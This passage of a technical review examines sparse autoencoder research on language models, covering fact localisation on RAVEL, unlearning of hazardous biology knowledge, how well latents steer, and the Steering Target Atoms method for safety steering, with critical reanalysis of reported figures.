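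Newer methods have not overtaken DAS on this task. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), from November, introduces a method that scores below DAS in all six columns, though it beats the other published methods in five of them. There has been more progress on the benchmark's wider set of tasks for locating concepts, where *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods that transform activations with nonlinear functions. This would mean that straight directions are not always the best units to swap.

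*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes RAVEL as one of eight standard tests for SAEs. Its version covers cities and Nobel laureates. It trains a multi-task mask on 7,000 examples and tests it on another 3,000. The answer should change in half of the training examples and stay the same in the rest. After swapping latents, it inserts the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error, because adding the error often lowered the score by about 0.02, possibly because the error from a Paris prompt still contains information about Paris.

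A combination of DAS and masking scored 0.87 on this version. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.717 for one set of SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which is the average of 0.698 for the intended change and 0.736 for isolation. If 0.717 and 0.87 are comparable, those SAEs close a little under 60 percent of the gap between doing nothing and the supervised result.

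The design of the SAE makes some difference. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on RAVEL at the usual levels of sparsity. These SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size, and the smallest has to reconstruct activations without the others, so they learn both broad and specific latents. They also reduce feature absorption, but less absorption does not always mean better isolation. *C²R* (2026) describes a training method that reduces both splitting and absorption but leaves the RAVEL score about the same. Scores also tended to rise when more latents were active per token, even above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very sparse SAE has to combine several concepts in each latent.

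The mask also contributes to a good score on this test. It is trained on thousands of labelled examples, so it can select a combination of latents that works even if each latent is poor on its own. This may be why the partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested could edit facts about as well as fully trained ones.

### How many latents hold a country

If latents were atomic units of knowledge, we might hope to find one latent, or at most a few, for a city's country. To study how a latent's effects vary across contexts, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, counted the latents that SAEBench's masking procedure selected for this attribute at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They used three SAEs, each with about 65,000 latents.

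| SAE type | Latents selected | Share of dictionary | Selected, but with fewer than eight measurable effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 12,900 | 20% | 5,185 |
| TopK | 2,828 | 4% | 1,661 |
| Matryoshka | 3,654 | 6% | 1,904 |

These numbers count against the simplest picture, in which "country" is a single latent that can be set to a new value. They do not show that moving Paris to Japan takes thousands of latents, because the same mask is used for every pair of cities in the data. It must include the latents for France, Japan, Brazil and every other country that might come up, and most of these are inactive for any given pair. A swap can change a latent only if that latent is active for at least one of the two cities. Karvonen and colleagues trained the SAEs in this collection with targets of 20 to 640 active latents per token, so even at the upper target, a single edit would change at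 most about 1,280 latents, and usually far fewer.

A mask can also include latents that the swap doesn't need, as long as they do no harm. Hoang and colleagues describe the procedure as finding the smallest subset that the swap requires, but nothing in the published settings enforces this. The original mask of Huang and colleagues had a sparsity penalty. The loss that Chaudhary and Geiger used has none, and Karvonen and colleagues, who followed their approach, list none among their settings.

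The gradient shows how this happens. Changing $m_j$ affects the mixed latent by

$$\frac{\partial z'_j}{\partial m_j} = \frac{1}{T}\,\sigma(m_j/T)\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(m_j/T)\bigr)\,\bigl(z_j^{\text{source}} - z_j^{\text{base}}\bigr) .$$

If a latent has the same value for both cities, the last factor is zero and the example does not change that latent's mask value. A latent that is inactive for every city in the training data therefore keeps its starting mask value, which determines whether it is counted. The last column of the table suggests that many selected latents are of little use, since between 40 and 59 percent had too few measurable effects for Hoang and colleagues to analyse.

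The three totals differ by a factor of more than four, although the model, layer and fact are the same. They depend heavily on the SAE and the masking procedure, so none of them can be the number of units in which Gemma stores a city's country. A closer estimate would require removing latents from the mask until the edit began to fail, and repeating this for single pairs of cities. Even then, the smallest set that works might not be unique, because near-duplicate latents can replace one another.

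### Removing a body of knowledge

Unlearning is a larger version of the same problem. It aims to remove a whole area of knowledge from a model, such as the biology useful for making weapons, and keep everything else. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tests this on two small Gemma chat models. It measures success with the biology questions in WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test used as an indirect measure of dangerous knowledge.

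Farrell and colleagues found that editing some individual biology-related latents, one at a time, made the model fail a subset of the questions, with minimal side effects outside biology. Ablating a latent was ineffective, so they had to clamp it to a negative value whenever it was active.

If the latent's natural value is 10, ablation moves the activation by 10, while a clamp at −100 moves it by 110. The clamp does nothing on unrelated text where the latent is inactive. But a latent cannot take a negative value on its own, so the clamp pushes the model into a state that the SAE cannot represent. This may disrupt the model's processing of biology questions more than it removes any particular knowledge.

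Covering more topics required editing several latents at once, and the side effects grew to be similar to or larger than those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, an existing method that fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve before this approach could compete with fine-tuning. The SAE edit also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit.

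Karvonen and colleagues turned the procedure into a standard test. They discard latents that are active too often on ordinary Wikipedia text, keep the 10 or 20 that are most often active on hazardous biology text, and clamp these to negative values as low as -200. Among the settings that preserve over 99 percent of the model's accuracy on other subjects, they report the one with the lowest accuracy on the biology questions. SAEs from the latest layers they tested in Gemma 2 2B and 9B scored near zero at every width, which is consistent with Farrell and colleagues' findings. By those layers, the model may already have used its knowledge to choose an answer.

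The other subjects in this test are US history, geography, computer science and human aging, which Karvonen and colleagues chose because they are unrelated to the hazardous material. They don't include ordinary biology, where an imprecise edit would probably do the most damage, so a model that had lost most of its knowledge of cells and viruses could still get an excellent score.

Several later papers propose better ways to use SAEs for unlearning. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defends clamping. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the SAE to guide changes to the model's internal representations, and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) aims for more selective removal with contrastive SAEs. To improve on the 2024 results, such methods need to remove many topics at once with fewer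 side effects than fine-tuning, including on neighbouring subjects. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) examines dictionary size. The narrower latents of a larger dictionary might spare more of ordinary biology, but the same 10 or 20 latents would also cover less of the material that someone wants to remove.

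## Why a latent that recognises a concept may not produce it

If the passages that activate a latent all mention hair, researchers label it "hair". This label describes only the encoder's side of the latent. The effect of steering depends on how all the later layers respond to the decoder direction, so steering with this latent may not make the model write about hair.

Training connects what activates a latent to what it writes only through reconstruction. When a latent is active on a word, its decoder direction has to restore part of the model's activation at that word. In an early layer, that activation mostly contains information about the current word. Near the end of the model, it increasingly contains information about the next word. An early latent might therefore be active on "hair" and add the information that the current word is "hair", while a late one might be active on "she combed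 her" and make "hair" more likely as the next word. The usual labelling method would label the early latent "hair", even though the late one makes the model say it.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately. They start by listing the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction seems to promote. For this they use the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and converts a vector directly into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

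$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_j = \mathbf{W}_U\,\text{LN}(\mathbf{d}_j)$$

Here $\text{LN}$ is the model's final normalisation and $\mathbf{W}_U$ is the matrix that normally turns the last activation into logits. The 20 tokens with the highest values form the latent's list $L_j$.

The input score compares this list with the tokens that activate the latent. Arad and colleagues take up to 100 sentences in which the latent is strongly active, and pick the token in each where it is most active. If $T_j$ is the set of those tokens, then

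$$S_{\text{in}}(j) = \frac{|T_j \cap L_j|}{|T_j|} .$$

The output score requires an intervention. The researchers give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and raise the latent by ten times the strength of the most active latent. They then find the token from $L_j$ that ranks highest among the model's predictions, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}}(j) = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

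Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a token's rank hardly affects the output score. Even a token ranked 1,000th keeps 99.6 percent of its probability. In practice, the score is close to the probability that the model's next token is the most likely one on the list.

A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Arad and colleagues steered with it after the opening "She saw a". At high strength, the model repeated "school". At medium strength, it wrote about a teacher, which they count as no effect, though it looks like a weaker version of the same one. The latent does influence the output, but it produces what usually follows "primary" rather than the word itself.

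The other latent, in layer 22, has "hair" and its variants at the top of its list. It has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it at a well-chosen strength made the model describe a girl in a crowd with messy hair, and steering it at high strength made the model repeat "hair". The tokens that activate this latent are not hair words, so someone who used those tokens to search for a hair latent could easily have missed it.

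Input and output scores change with depth. The researchers sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using dictionaries of about 16,000 latents. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Latents in the layers between mostly scored low on both.

Some of this may come from the logit lens, which treats a decoder direction as if it went straight to the output. That approximation is reasonable near the end of a model but poor at the start. Arad and colleagues reply that even latents in layers 0 and 1 often have coherent lists that match the tokens activating them. This shows that the lists describe early latents' inputs well, but an early latent could still strongly and consistently affect tokens that are not on its list, as the "primary" latent does.

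A few latents score highly on both measures, but they are less useful for steering than their output scores suggest. One in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B is active on "contact", but steering with it produced "lenses". Another, for "mission", produced "statement". Both words were lower down on the latents' lists, so they counted as successes in the output score. Across the sample, latents with high input scores tended to produce words that often occur beside the concept word.

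The output score also favours concepts that have characteristic words. A latent that made a model more cautious without promoting any particular token would score badly, even if it were the unit someone needed.

### What filtering adds on AxBench

Arad and colleagues then used the output score to discard latents before steering. They sampled continuations of 50 neutral openings and counted how many tokens from the latent's list appeared in each. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per continuation for all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Keeping a random subset of the same size made no difference. Filtering also helped when they used only latents from later layers, so the benefit doesn't come only from favouring later layers. But the output score and the measure of success both use the same list of 20 tokens.

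AxBench is a more independent test, because a language model judges whether the concept is present. These are the average scores, out of 2, for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B:

| SAE latents kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as published by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, as rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
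| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a twofold to threefold improvement, which is true relative to the published scores, but their own run without the filter had already beaten those scores. Compared with that run, filtering raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31. At layer 31, about three quarters of the total improvement was already present in the unfiltered run.

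Arad and colleagues suggest that their baseline was higher because they sampled different instructions or because ratings by a language model are unstable. The way they averaged the ratings may also have contributed. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer, whereas Arad and colleagues first average each rating over five answers and then take the harmonic mean, which never gives a lower result and often gives a higher one. Suppose one answer contains the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another follows the instruction but lacks the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. Under AxBench's method both answers score 0, so their average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2.

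Filtering also makes the comparison with supervised methods uneven, because each AxBench concept comes with one latent, and discarding the latent discards the concept. The filtered scores are therefore averages over the remaining concepts, while the scores for LoRA (0.602 and 0.580) cover all the concepts. Arad and colleagues do not report how many concepts remained, only that a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 percent of the latents they had sampled at random from all layers. Most latents at layer 20, just under halfway through the model's 42 layers, probably have low output scores, so the 0.546 may be based on a small share of the 500 concepts. The drop from 0.373 to 0.338 as the threshold rises also suggests some noise.

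The output score is still useful for choosing among several candidate latents. It takes about six seconds per latent on one graphics processor and needs no examples of the concept. But it cannot help when a concept has no good latent, and filtering by the score may remove a concept that someone chose in advance.

### Whether more interpretable dictionaries steer better

If labels were a good guide to effects, SAEs with more interpretable latents should be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that proposed Steering Target Atoms, tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs, using five designs at six levels of sparsity on three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B).

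To score interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each sampled latent and then used it to predict which new passages would activate the latent. This tests only the input side. For steering, the researchers used AxBench's procedure on 100 labelled latents from each SAE. They then compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which, when there are no ties, is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

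The coefficient was 0.298, meaning that the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for unrelated rankings. The coefficient was highest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active latents per token. With about 520 active latents it was −0.22, which is not distinguishable from zero with only 15 SAEs at each level. Averaged over the six levels of sparsity, the coefficient was 0.165, so some of the overall relationship may arise because sparsity affects both interpretability and steering. The comparison uses averages for whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the more interpretable latents within one SAE are better for steering.

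Like Arad and colleagues, Wang, Hu and colleagues then selected latents by their effects. Their measure is the change in what they call token confidence when someone amplifies the latent:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_i$$

Here $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the model's $k$ highest next-token probabilities. For $k$ above 1, a higher value generally means a more confident model, although they write that a lower value does. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.31. The mistake does not affect the selection, which uses only the size of the change.

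| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting by output score raised the steering score by 71 to 80 percent. This supports Arad and colleagues more cleanly than their own AxBench comparison does, because the baseline comes from the same experiment. The advantage of the newer measure is less certain. The paper reports the newer measure's average improvement over the output score as 52.52 percent, but the averages in the table imply 41, 37 and 13 percent. The researchers also tested several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the best, so part of the gain may come from choosing after seeing the results.

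After this selection, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared. The 2025 version compares interpretability with the percentage by which selection improved each SAE's steering, and finds a coefficient of −0.069. This is a poor test because an SAE that already steered well has less room to improve. The published version, by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes a better comparison, between interpretability and the steering score after selection, and again reports a coefficient of about zero. So among latents with large effects on the output, how easily someone can describe what activates them seems unrelated to how well they steer.

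### One latent in many contexts

The output score uses a single neutral prompt, but a latent might have different effects in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues studied this by ablating the same latent in up to 64 contexts where it was active. They recorded how each ablation changed the logits of all tokens, relative to a run that used the SAE's full reconstruction. Each latent then has a cloud of points, where each point is the set of logit changes in one context.

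At the layer where the edit takes place, ablation always moves the activation along the same line, by $-z_j\mathbf{d}_j$. The rest of the model then transforms that change. For a small edit in context $c$, the change in the logits is roughly

$$\boldsymbol{\Delta}_j^{(c)} \approx -z_j^{(c)}\, \mathbf{W}_U \mathbf{J}_c\, \mathbf{d}_j ,$$

where the matrix $\mathbf{J}_c$ describes how the remaining layers respond to small changes in that context. The decoder direction is fixed, but $\mathbf{J}_c$ depends on the rest of the prompt, and so does the direction of the final effect. To measure consistency, Hoang and colleagues averaged the cosine between the effects over all pairs of contexts:

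$$C_{\text{ray}}(j) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \cos\bigl(\boldsymbol{\Delta}_j^{(a)}, \boldsymbol{\Delta}_j^{(b)}\bigr)$$

A latent needed an average of at least 0.80 to count as having one consistent direction of effect. Latents that fell short were checked for other patterns, such as effects that stay within a plane or another small set of directions.

They expected the answer to depend on the latent's function, which they described using two terms from programming. A value-like latent carries a fixed piece of information, such as a link to France, so its effect might be similar wherever it is active. A pointer-like latent supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. It should help raise the logit for "apple" when that word is "apple" and for "car" when it is "car", so it could work perfectly and still have no fixed direction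 of effect.

The researchers used the latents that the RAVEL mask had selected for a city's country as value-like latents. To find pointer-like latents, they used four tasks whose answers depend on the prompt: copying from a repeated sequence, matching words to arbitrary labels, applying made-up rules, and translating words. They treat translation as a mixed case because it also needs stored vocabulary. They selected latents active on at least 90 percent of a task's examples, regardless of the particular words.

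These latents matter for the tasks. Ablating the nine found in one SAE for the label-matching task cut accuracy on problems the model had previously solved from 100 to 18.4 percent. Ablating nine other latents with similar activity lowered it only to 93.6 percent on average.

The table adds up the results for the three SAEs, all at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It leaves out value-like latents with too few measurable effects, and counts a pointer-like latent once for each task it was selected for.

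| Pattern of effects | Value-like latents | Pointer-like latents |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| A small set of directions | 2,032 (19.1%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Opposite directions or separate clusters | 26 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Spread over many directions | 2,589 (24.4%) | 74 (31.0%) |
| No pattern fitted | 5,960 (56.1%) | 159 (66.5%) |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

Value-like latents had more structured effects, but almost none had the single consistent direction one might expect of a latent for a country. In most structured cases, the effects varied along several directions. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a latent for France could make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and a change of language or grammar more likely in another.

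The 0.2 percent figure calls for caution for three reasons. First, the threshold is strict. If every effect consists of a shared part plus an unrelated remainder, an average cosine of 0.80 requires each effect to have a cosine of about 0.89 with the shared direction. A latent whose effects have a cosine of 0.7 with that direction would fall well below the threshold but might still steer usefully. Second, the measure counts equal increases to every token's logit, which don't change the model's predictions. Third, the RAVEL mask can include latents that the edit does not need, so some of the 10,632 may have little to do with countries.

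The choice of layer may matter even more. Hoang and colleagues tested only layer 12, which is close to the middle of Gemma 2 2B, where Arad and colleagues found few latents with high output scores. Latents in the last third of the model have fewer layers between them and the output, so their effects should vary less with context. Hoang and colleagues also removed latents instead of amplifying them. Strongly amplifying a latent could have a more uniform effect than removing it, although it would also be more likely to damage the text.

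### Changing the strength

Researchers who validate a label by steering usually test one latent at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that this covers one cell of a grid whose columns are steering coefficients and whose rows are interventions (one latent, several latents together, or a random direction). They tested much of this grid on Qwen3-1.7B and repeated parts of it on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

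The clearest change in kind came from suppressing the Gemma latent for AI disclaimers, which makes the model say "we". Without steering, 97.2 percent of answers to three introspective questions contained a disclaimer and 5.6 percent used the collective voice. At a coefficient of −200, 61.1 percent contained a disclaimer, and every answer used the collective voice whether or not it contained one. This is less surprising given that the latent's full label includes comparisons between AI and humans, because a model that stops contrasting itself with humans might well begin to say "we".

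Without steering, 87.5 percent of Qwen's answers contained a disclaimer. The share fell to 3.1 percent at −1000 and 0 percent at +1000. At +500, where the model adopted a contemplative voice, it was 34.4 percent. If the latent simply represented disclaimers, turning it up should not suppress them.

But the original label may have been wrong. When the researchers gave passages that strongly activated the latent to two fresh copies of Claude Opus 4.7, both described the latent as introspective reflection on personal thoughts, and neither mentioned disclaimers. Under that description, a contemplative voice at +500 is more of what the latent already recognises. The new description still leaves out how widely the effect applies. Given text written at +500, two labellers independently described contemplation "applied indiscriminately to any topic", including recipes and car engines.

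### Suppressing several latents together

Qwen's recipes were ruined only when three latents were suppressed together: the disclaimer latent, one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder at the cosmos. With all three at −500, the text kept the recipe format but filled it with invented codes, such as "Vc. 100+" in place of an ingredient. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen think the model can make up for losing one latent by relying on the other two.

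The joint edit is also a much larger push, however. For three directions of length 1, the length of the sum is

$$\|\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2 + \mathbf{d}_3\| = \sqrt{3 + 2(\cos\theta_{12} + \cos\theta_{13} + \cos\theta_{23})} .$$

The cosines here are −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, which makes the sum 1.91 long. At −500, the three latents together move the activation by about 956, nearly twice as far as one latent does. The researchers therefore compared the joint edit with other pushes of similar size:

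| Intervention | Completions | With invented codes | With loops or almost no text | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three chosen latents at −500 | 72 | 7 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Philosophy latent alone at −1000 | 90 | 1 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions at −1000 | 2,400 | 6 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five other sets of three latents at −500 | 360 | 0 | 8.3–54.2% | 0.30–1.17 |

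Lexical diversity is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words, relative to the same ratio without steering. A value of 0.56 means the text was much more repetitive than normal.

The joint edit produced 7 flagged completions out of 72, against 6 out of 2,400 for random directions. By the usual statistical standards, this difference is far too large to be chance, although completions of the same prompt are not fully independent. The difference also holds on the recipe prompt alone, at 4 of 12 against 2 of 400. When the researchers read the flagged texts, they found that three of the six from random directions, but none of the seven from the joint edit, contained only ordinary abbreviations such as "fiscal year (FY)".

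The control shows a difference in the type of damage. The detector searches for codes like those the joint edit produced, so it would miss most other failures. On the general test for loops and missing text, random directions did twice as badly as the three latents. The comparison with a single latent is more relevant to the claim that latents compensate for one another, and the difference there is smaller. At equal size, the single-latent edit caused invented codes less often, but it also made the text repetitive, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

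The results from the other two models are better evidence that direction matters as well as size, because the researchers used the general test on them. In Gemma, amplifying three latents together ruined 58.3 percent of answers to practical questions, compared with 1.7 percent for random pushes of the same size. In Llama, suppressing three latents together ruined 20.8 percent, while random pushes ruined none. But suppressing one Llama latent with a push of similar size ruined 12.5 percent and left the text just as repetitive, so the joint edit may have done more damage mainly because it was larger.

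### Degraded text that passes the checks

The general test in these experiments flags a text if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row, or contains at least 21 identical characters in a row. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that tests of this kind, which they describe as standard in steering research, miss a great deal. When they amplified the three Qwen latents together at +500, the test flagged none of the answers to practical questions, even though lexical diversity had fallen to 0.35 and every answer either repeated a five-word phrase or had an unusually small vocabulary. The test also flagged nothing for the contemplative voice at +500, but only 12 of 96 answers were free of such repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

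Another common check measures how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model, on the assumption that broken text will be surprising. In Qwen, broken text tended to be less surprising than a change of style. One latent made the model put commas between disconnected words, and this text was only 1.3 times as surprising as normal, since a repeated pattern is easy to predict. The contemplative voice was 6.8 times as surprising, because the unsteered model would seldom write that way. A filter based on surprise would therefore keep the broken text and reject the change of style. Arad and colleagues used a related measure, perplexity, to choose the steering strength for each latent, so they may sometimes have favoured strengths that produced repetitive text. Their final AxBench scores are less affected, because a language model also rated fluency.

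Measuring lexical diversity detects many of these failures but misses others. One of the unrelated sets of three latents produced loops or almost no text in 54.2 percent of completions, but its average lexical diversity was 1.17, which is higher than normal. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore use both tests, though they have not checked their thresholds against human ratings.

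## Choosing latents by comparing contrasting examples

A latent's label is a poor guide to its effect in steering, and testing every latent in a dictionary takes a lot of compute. Researchers can instead collect pairs of answers that differ in one quality, such as safety, and keep the latents that activate differently on the two answers. Wang and colleagues use this approach in Steering Target Atoms, their method for locating atomic knowledge components.

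### Steering Target Atoms step by step

The method starts with $N$ questions, each with a positive answer (for example, a safe one) and a negative answer (an unsafe one).

1. Run the model on each question followed by its positive answer, and encode the activation at every answer token with the SAE.
2. Average each latent's strength over those tokens. This gives $\bar z_{ij}^{+}$ for question $i$ and latent $j$.
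3. Do the same with the negative answers to get $\bar z_{ij}^{-}$.
4. For each latent, compute the average difference in strength, $\Delta z_j$, and the difference in how often it is active, $\Delta f_j$.
5. Keep the latents for which both differences reach a threshold, and add up their decoder directions, each multiplied by its difference in strength.

In symbols,

$$\Delta z_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\bar z_{ij}^{+} - \bar z_{ij}^{-}\bigr), \qquad \Delta f_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\mathbb{1}[\bar z_{ij}^{+} > 0] - \mathbb{1}[\bar z_{ij}^{-} > 0]\bigr)$$

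$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_{j\,:\,\Delta z_j \geq \tau_z,\ \Delta f_j \geq \tau_f} \Delta z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j ,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the thresholds are $\tau_z = 0.5$ for strength and $\tau_f = 0.25$ for frequency, and there are three latents:

| Latent | Difference in strength | Difference in frequency | How this could happen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
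| A | 2.0 | 0.75 | Active on most safe answers and few unsafe ones | Kept |
| B | 3.0 | 0 | Active on every answer, but more strongly on safe ones | Dropped |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | Active more often on safe answers, but only faintly | Dropped |

The steering vector is then $2.0\,\mathbf{d}_A$. Without the frequency threshold, it would be $2.0\,\mathbf{d}_A + 3.0\,\mathbf{d}_B$, and the largest contribution would come from latent B, which appears in safe and unsafe answers alike.

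Answer length can skew the frequency count. A latent's average is above zero if the latent is active on even one token of the answer, so a longer answer gives every latent more chances to be counted. If the safe answers in a dataset are usually longer than the unsafe ones, latents unrelated to safety can pass the threshold.

The published formula also adds the decoder's offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ to the steering vector. This may be a mistake, because the offset would push the model in the same direction for every concept and would cancel out in a difference between two reconstructions.

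### Why the method subtracts codes

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, explain why computing an ordinary difference vector and then passing it through the SAE gives misleading results about which latents it contains. They built a corrigibility vector for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B from 340 pairs of prompts, then encoded both it and a vector of zeros with a Gemma Scope SAE. Four of the five most active latents were the same in both cases, and the top one had a strength of 95.04 for the corrigibility vector and 89.06 for the zeros.

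The encoder's offset, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$, causes this. A steering vector is much shorter than a normal activation, so the offset dominates the result. Making the vector longer does not fix this. Real activations share a component whatever the text, and the SAE learns an offset to cancel it. For the top latent, this component is strongly negative on ordinary text, and an offset of 86.20 brings the total back to about zero. Subtracting one activation from another removes the shared component, so nothing cancels the offset and the latent appears very active.

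The second problem is that a latent cannot have negative strength, but the difference between two activations can include a decrease in a latent. Of the latents active on the positive or negative corrigibility prompts, 51.2 percent were more active on the negative ones. Encoding the difference vector sets such latents to zero, and it can also activate unrelated ones. Mayne and colleagues found a latent that was active on negative prompts and had a cosine of −0.82 with another latent that was rarely active on either kind. Moving away from the first latent meant moving towards the second, so encoding the vector activated the second.

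Encoding both sides before subtracting avoids these problems, because the SAE then receives only real activations and the differences can be positive or negative. Mayne and colleagues suggested this order but had not yet tested it. However, each difference then depends on two imperfect reconstructions.

Steering Target Atoms follows this order, and the linearity of the decoder shows how its vector relates to that of contrastive activation addition. If both methods average over the same tokens, the ordinary difference vector is

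$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{diff}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \Delta z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + \Delta\mathbf{e} ,$$

where $\Delta\mathbf{e}$ is the average difference between the reconstruction errors on the two sides. Steering Target Atoms drops $\Delta\mathbf{e}$ and every latent below the thresholds. It also drops every latent that is more active on negative answers. For a contrast like the corrigibility one, that would be about half of the latents involved, so the method adds what safe answers contain without removing what unsafe answers contain.

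### Results on safety

Wang and colleagues tested the method on SafeEdit, which combines nine categories of unsafe content with 48 jailbreak attacks, and on RealToxicPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to make models produce toxic text. The safety columns below show the mean of the two defence rates. The other columns show accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

| Method | Safety: Gemma 2 9B base | Safety: Gemma 2 9B instruction-tuned | Safety: Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K: Gemma 2 9B base | GSM8K: Gemma 2 9B instruction-tuned | GSM8K: Llama 3.1 8B |
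|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.97 | 83.89 | 59.08 | 67.55 | 75.66 | 43.97 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 79.88 | 95.12 | 70.74 | 68.54 | 75.21 | 44.35 |
| SAE latents without thresholds | 80.98 | 94.58 | 71.36 | 69.07 | 72.63 | 43.44 |
| Steering Target Atoms | 83.45 | 97.56 | 72.23 | 65.05 | 71.65 | 39.35 |
| DPO | 69.76 | 98.47 | – | 69.83 | 75.36 | – |

Steering Target Atoms beat contrastive activation addition on all three models, by 3.6, 2.4 and 1.5 percentage points. On the instruction-tuned model, it failed half as often (2.4 percent against 4.9 percent). It also beat both safety prompts that Wang and colleagues tried. DPO (direct preference optimisation), which fine-tunes a model on preferred and rejected answers, did slightly better than Steering Target Atoms on the instruction-tuned model and much worse on the base model.

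The row without thresholds is the most informative comparison, because it uses the same SAE and the same contrast as the full method. (The paper names this baseline after AxBench, but AxBench steers with one latent at a time.) On Llama 3.1 8B, the thresholds added less than a point. Nearly all of their benefit came from the frequency threshold. Removing it lowered the safety score by 2.3 points on the base Gemma model and 2.9 on the instruction-tuned one, while removing the strength threshold changed the score by no more than 0.05 points on either.

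Wang and colleagues also tried steering with one refusal latent, following O'Brien and colleagues. On both Gemma models, the safety score was slightly lower than without steering. They describe the approach as very sensitive to its settings, so a better-tuned version might have worked better.

The method does not need much data. With four pairs, steering raised the base Gemma model's defence rate on SafeEdit from 62.30 to 74.60 percent, and the improvement levelled off at around 128 pairs. Below 32 pairs, however, the frequency estimates are rough, and Steering Target Atoms did slightly worse on SafeEdit than contrastive activation addition.

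### What else the edit changed

The results offer little evidence that the method isolates safety. In all three models, Steering Target Atoms had the lowest GSM8K score of any steering or prompting method in the main comparison. Accuracy fell from 75.66 to 71.65 percent on the instruction-tuned model and from 43.97 to 39.35 percent on Llama, whereas contrastive activation addition left both almost unchanged. Scores on MMLU, the broad knowledge exam, fell by only 1.8 points on the instruction-tuned model and hardly changed on the other two.

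Wang and colleagues call the side effects minor, citing a drop in average general performance from 51.04 to 49.12 on the instruction-tuned model. But that average combines the two accuracies with a fluency score of about 5, as if all three used the same scale. Fluency barely changed, so including it shrinks the apparent loss by a third. The two accuracies alone fell by an average of 2.9 points, compared with 0.9 for contrastive activation addition.

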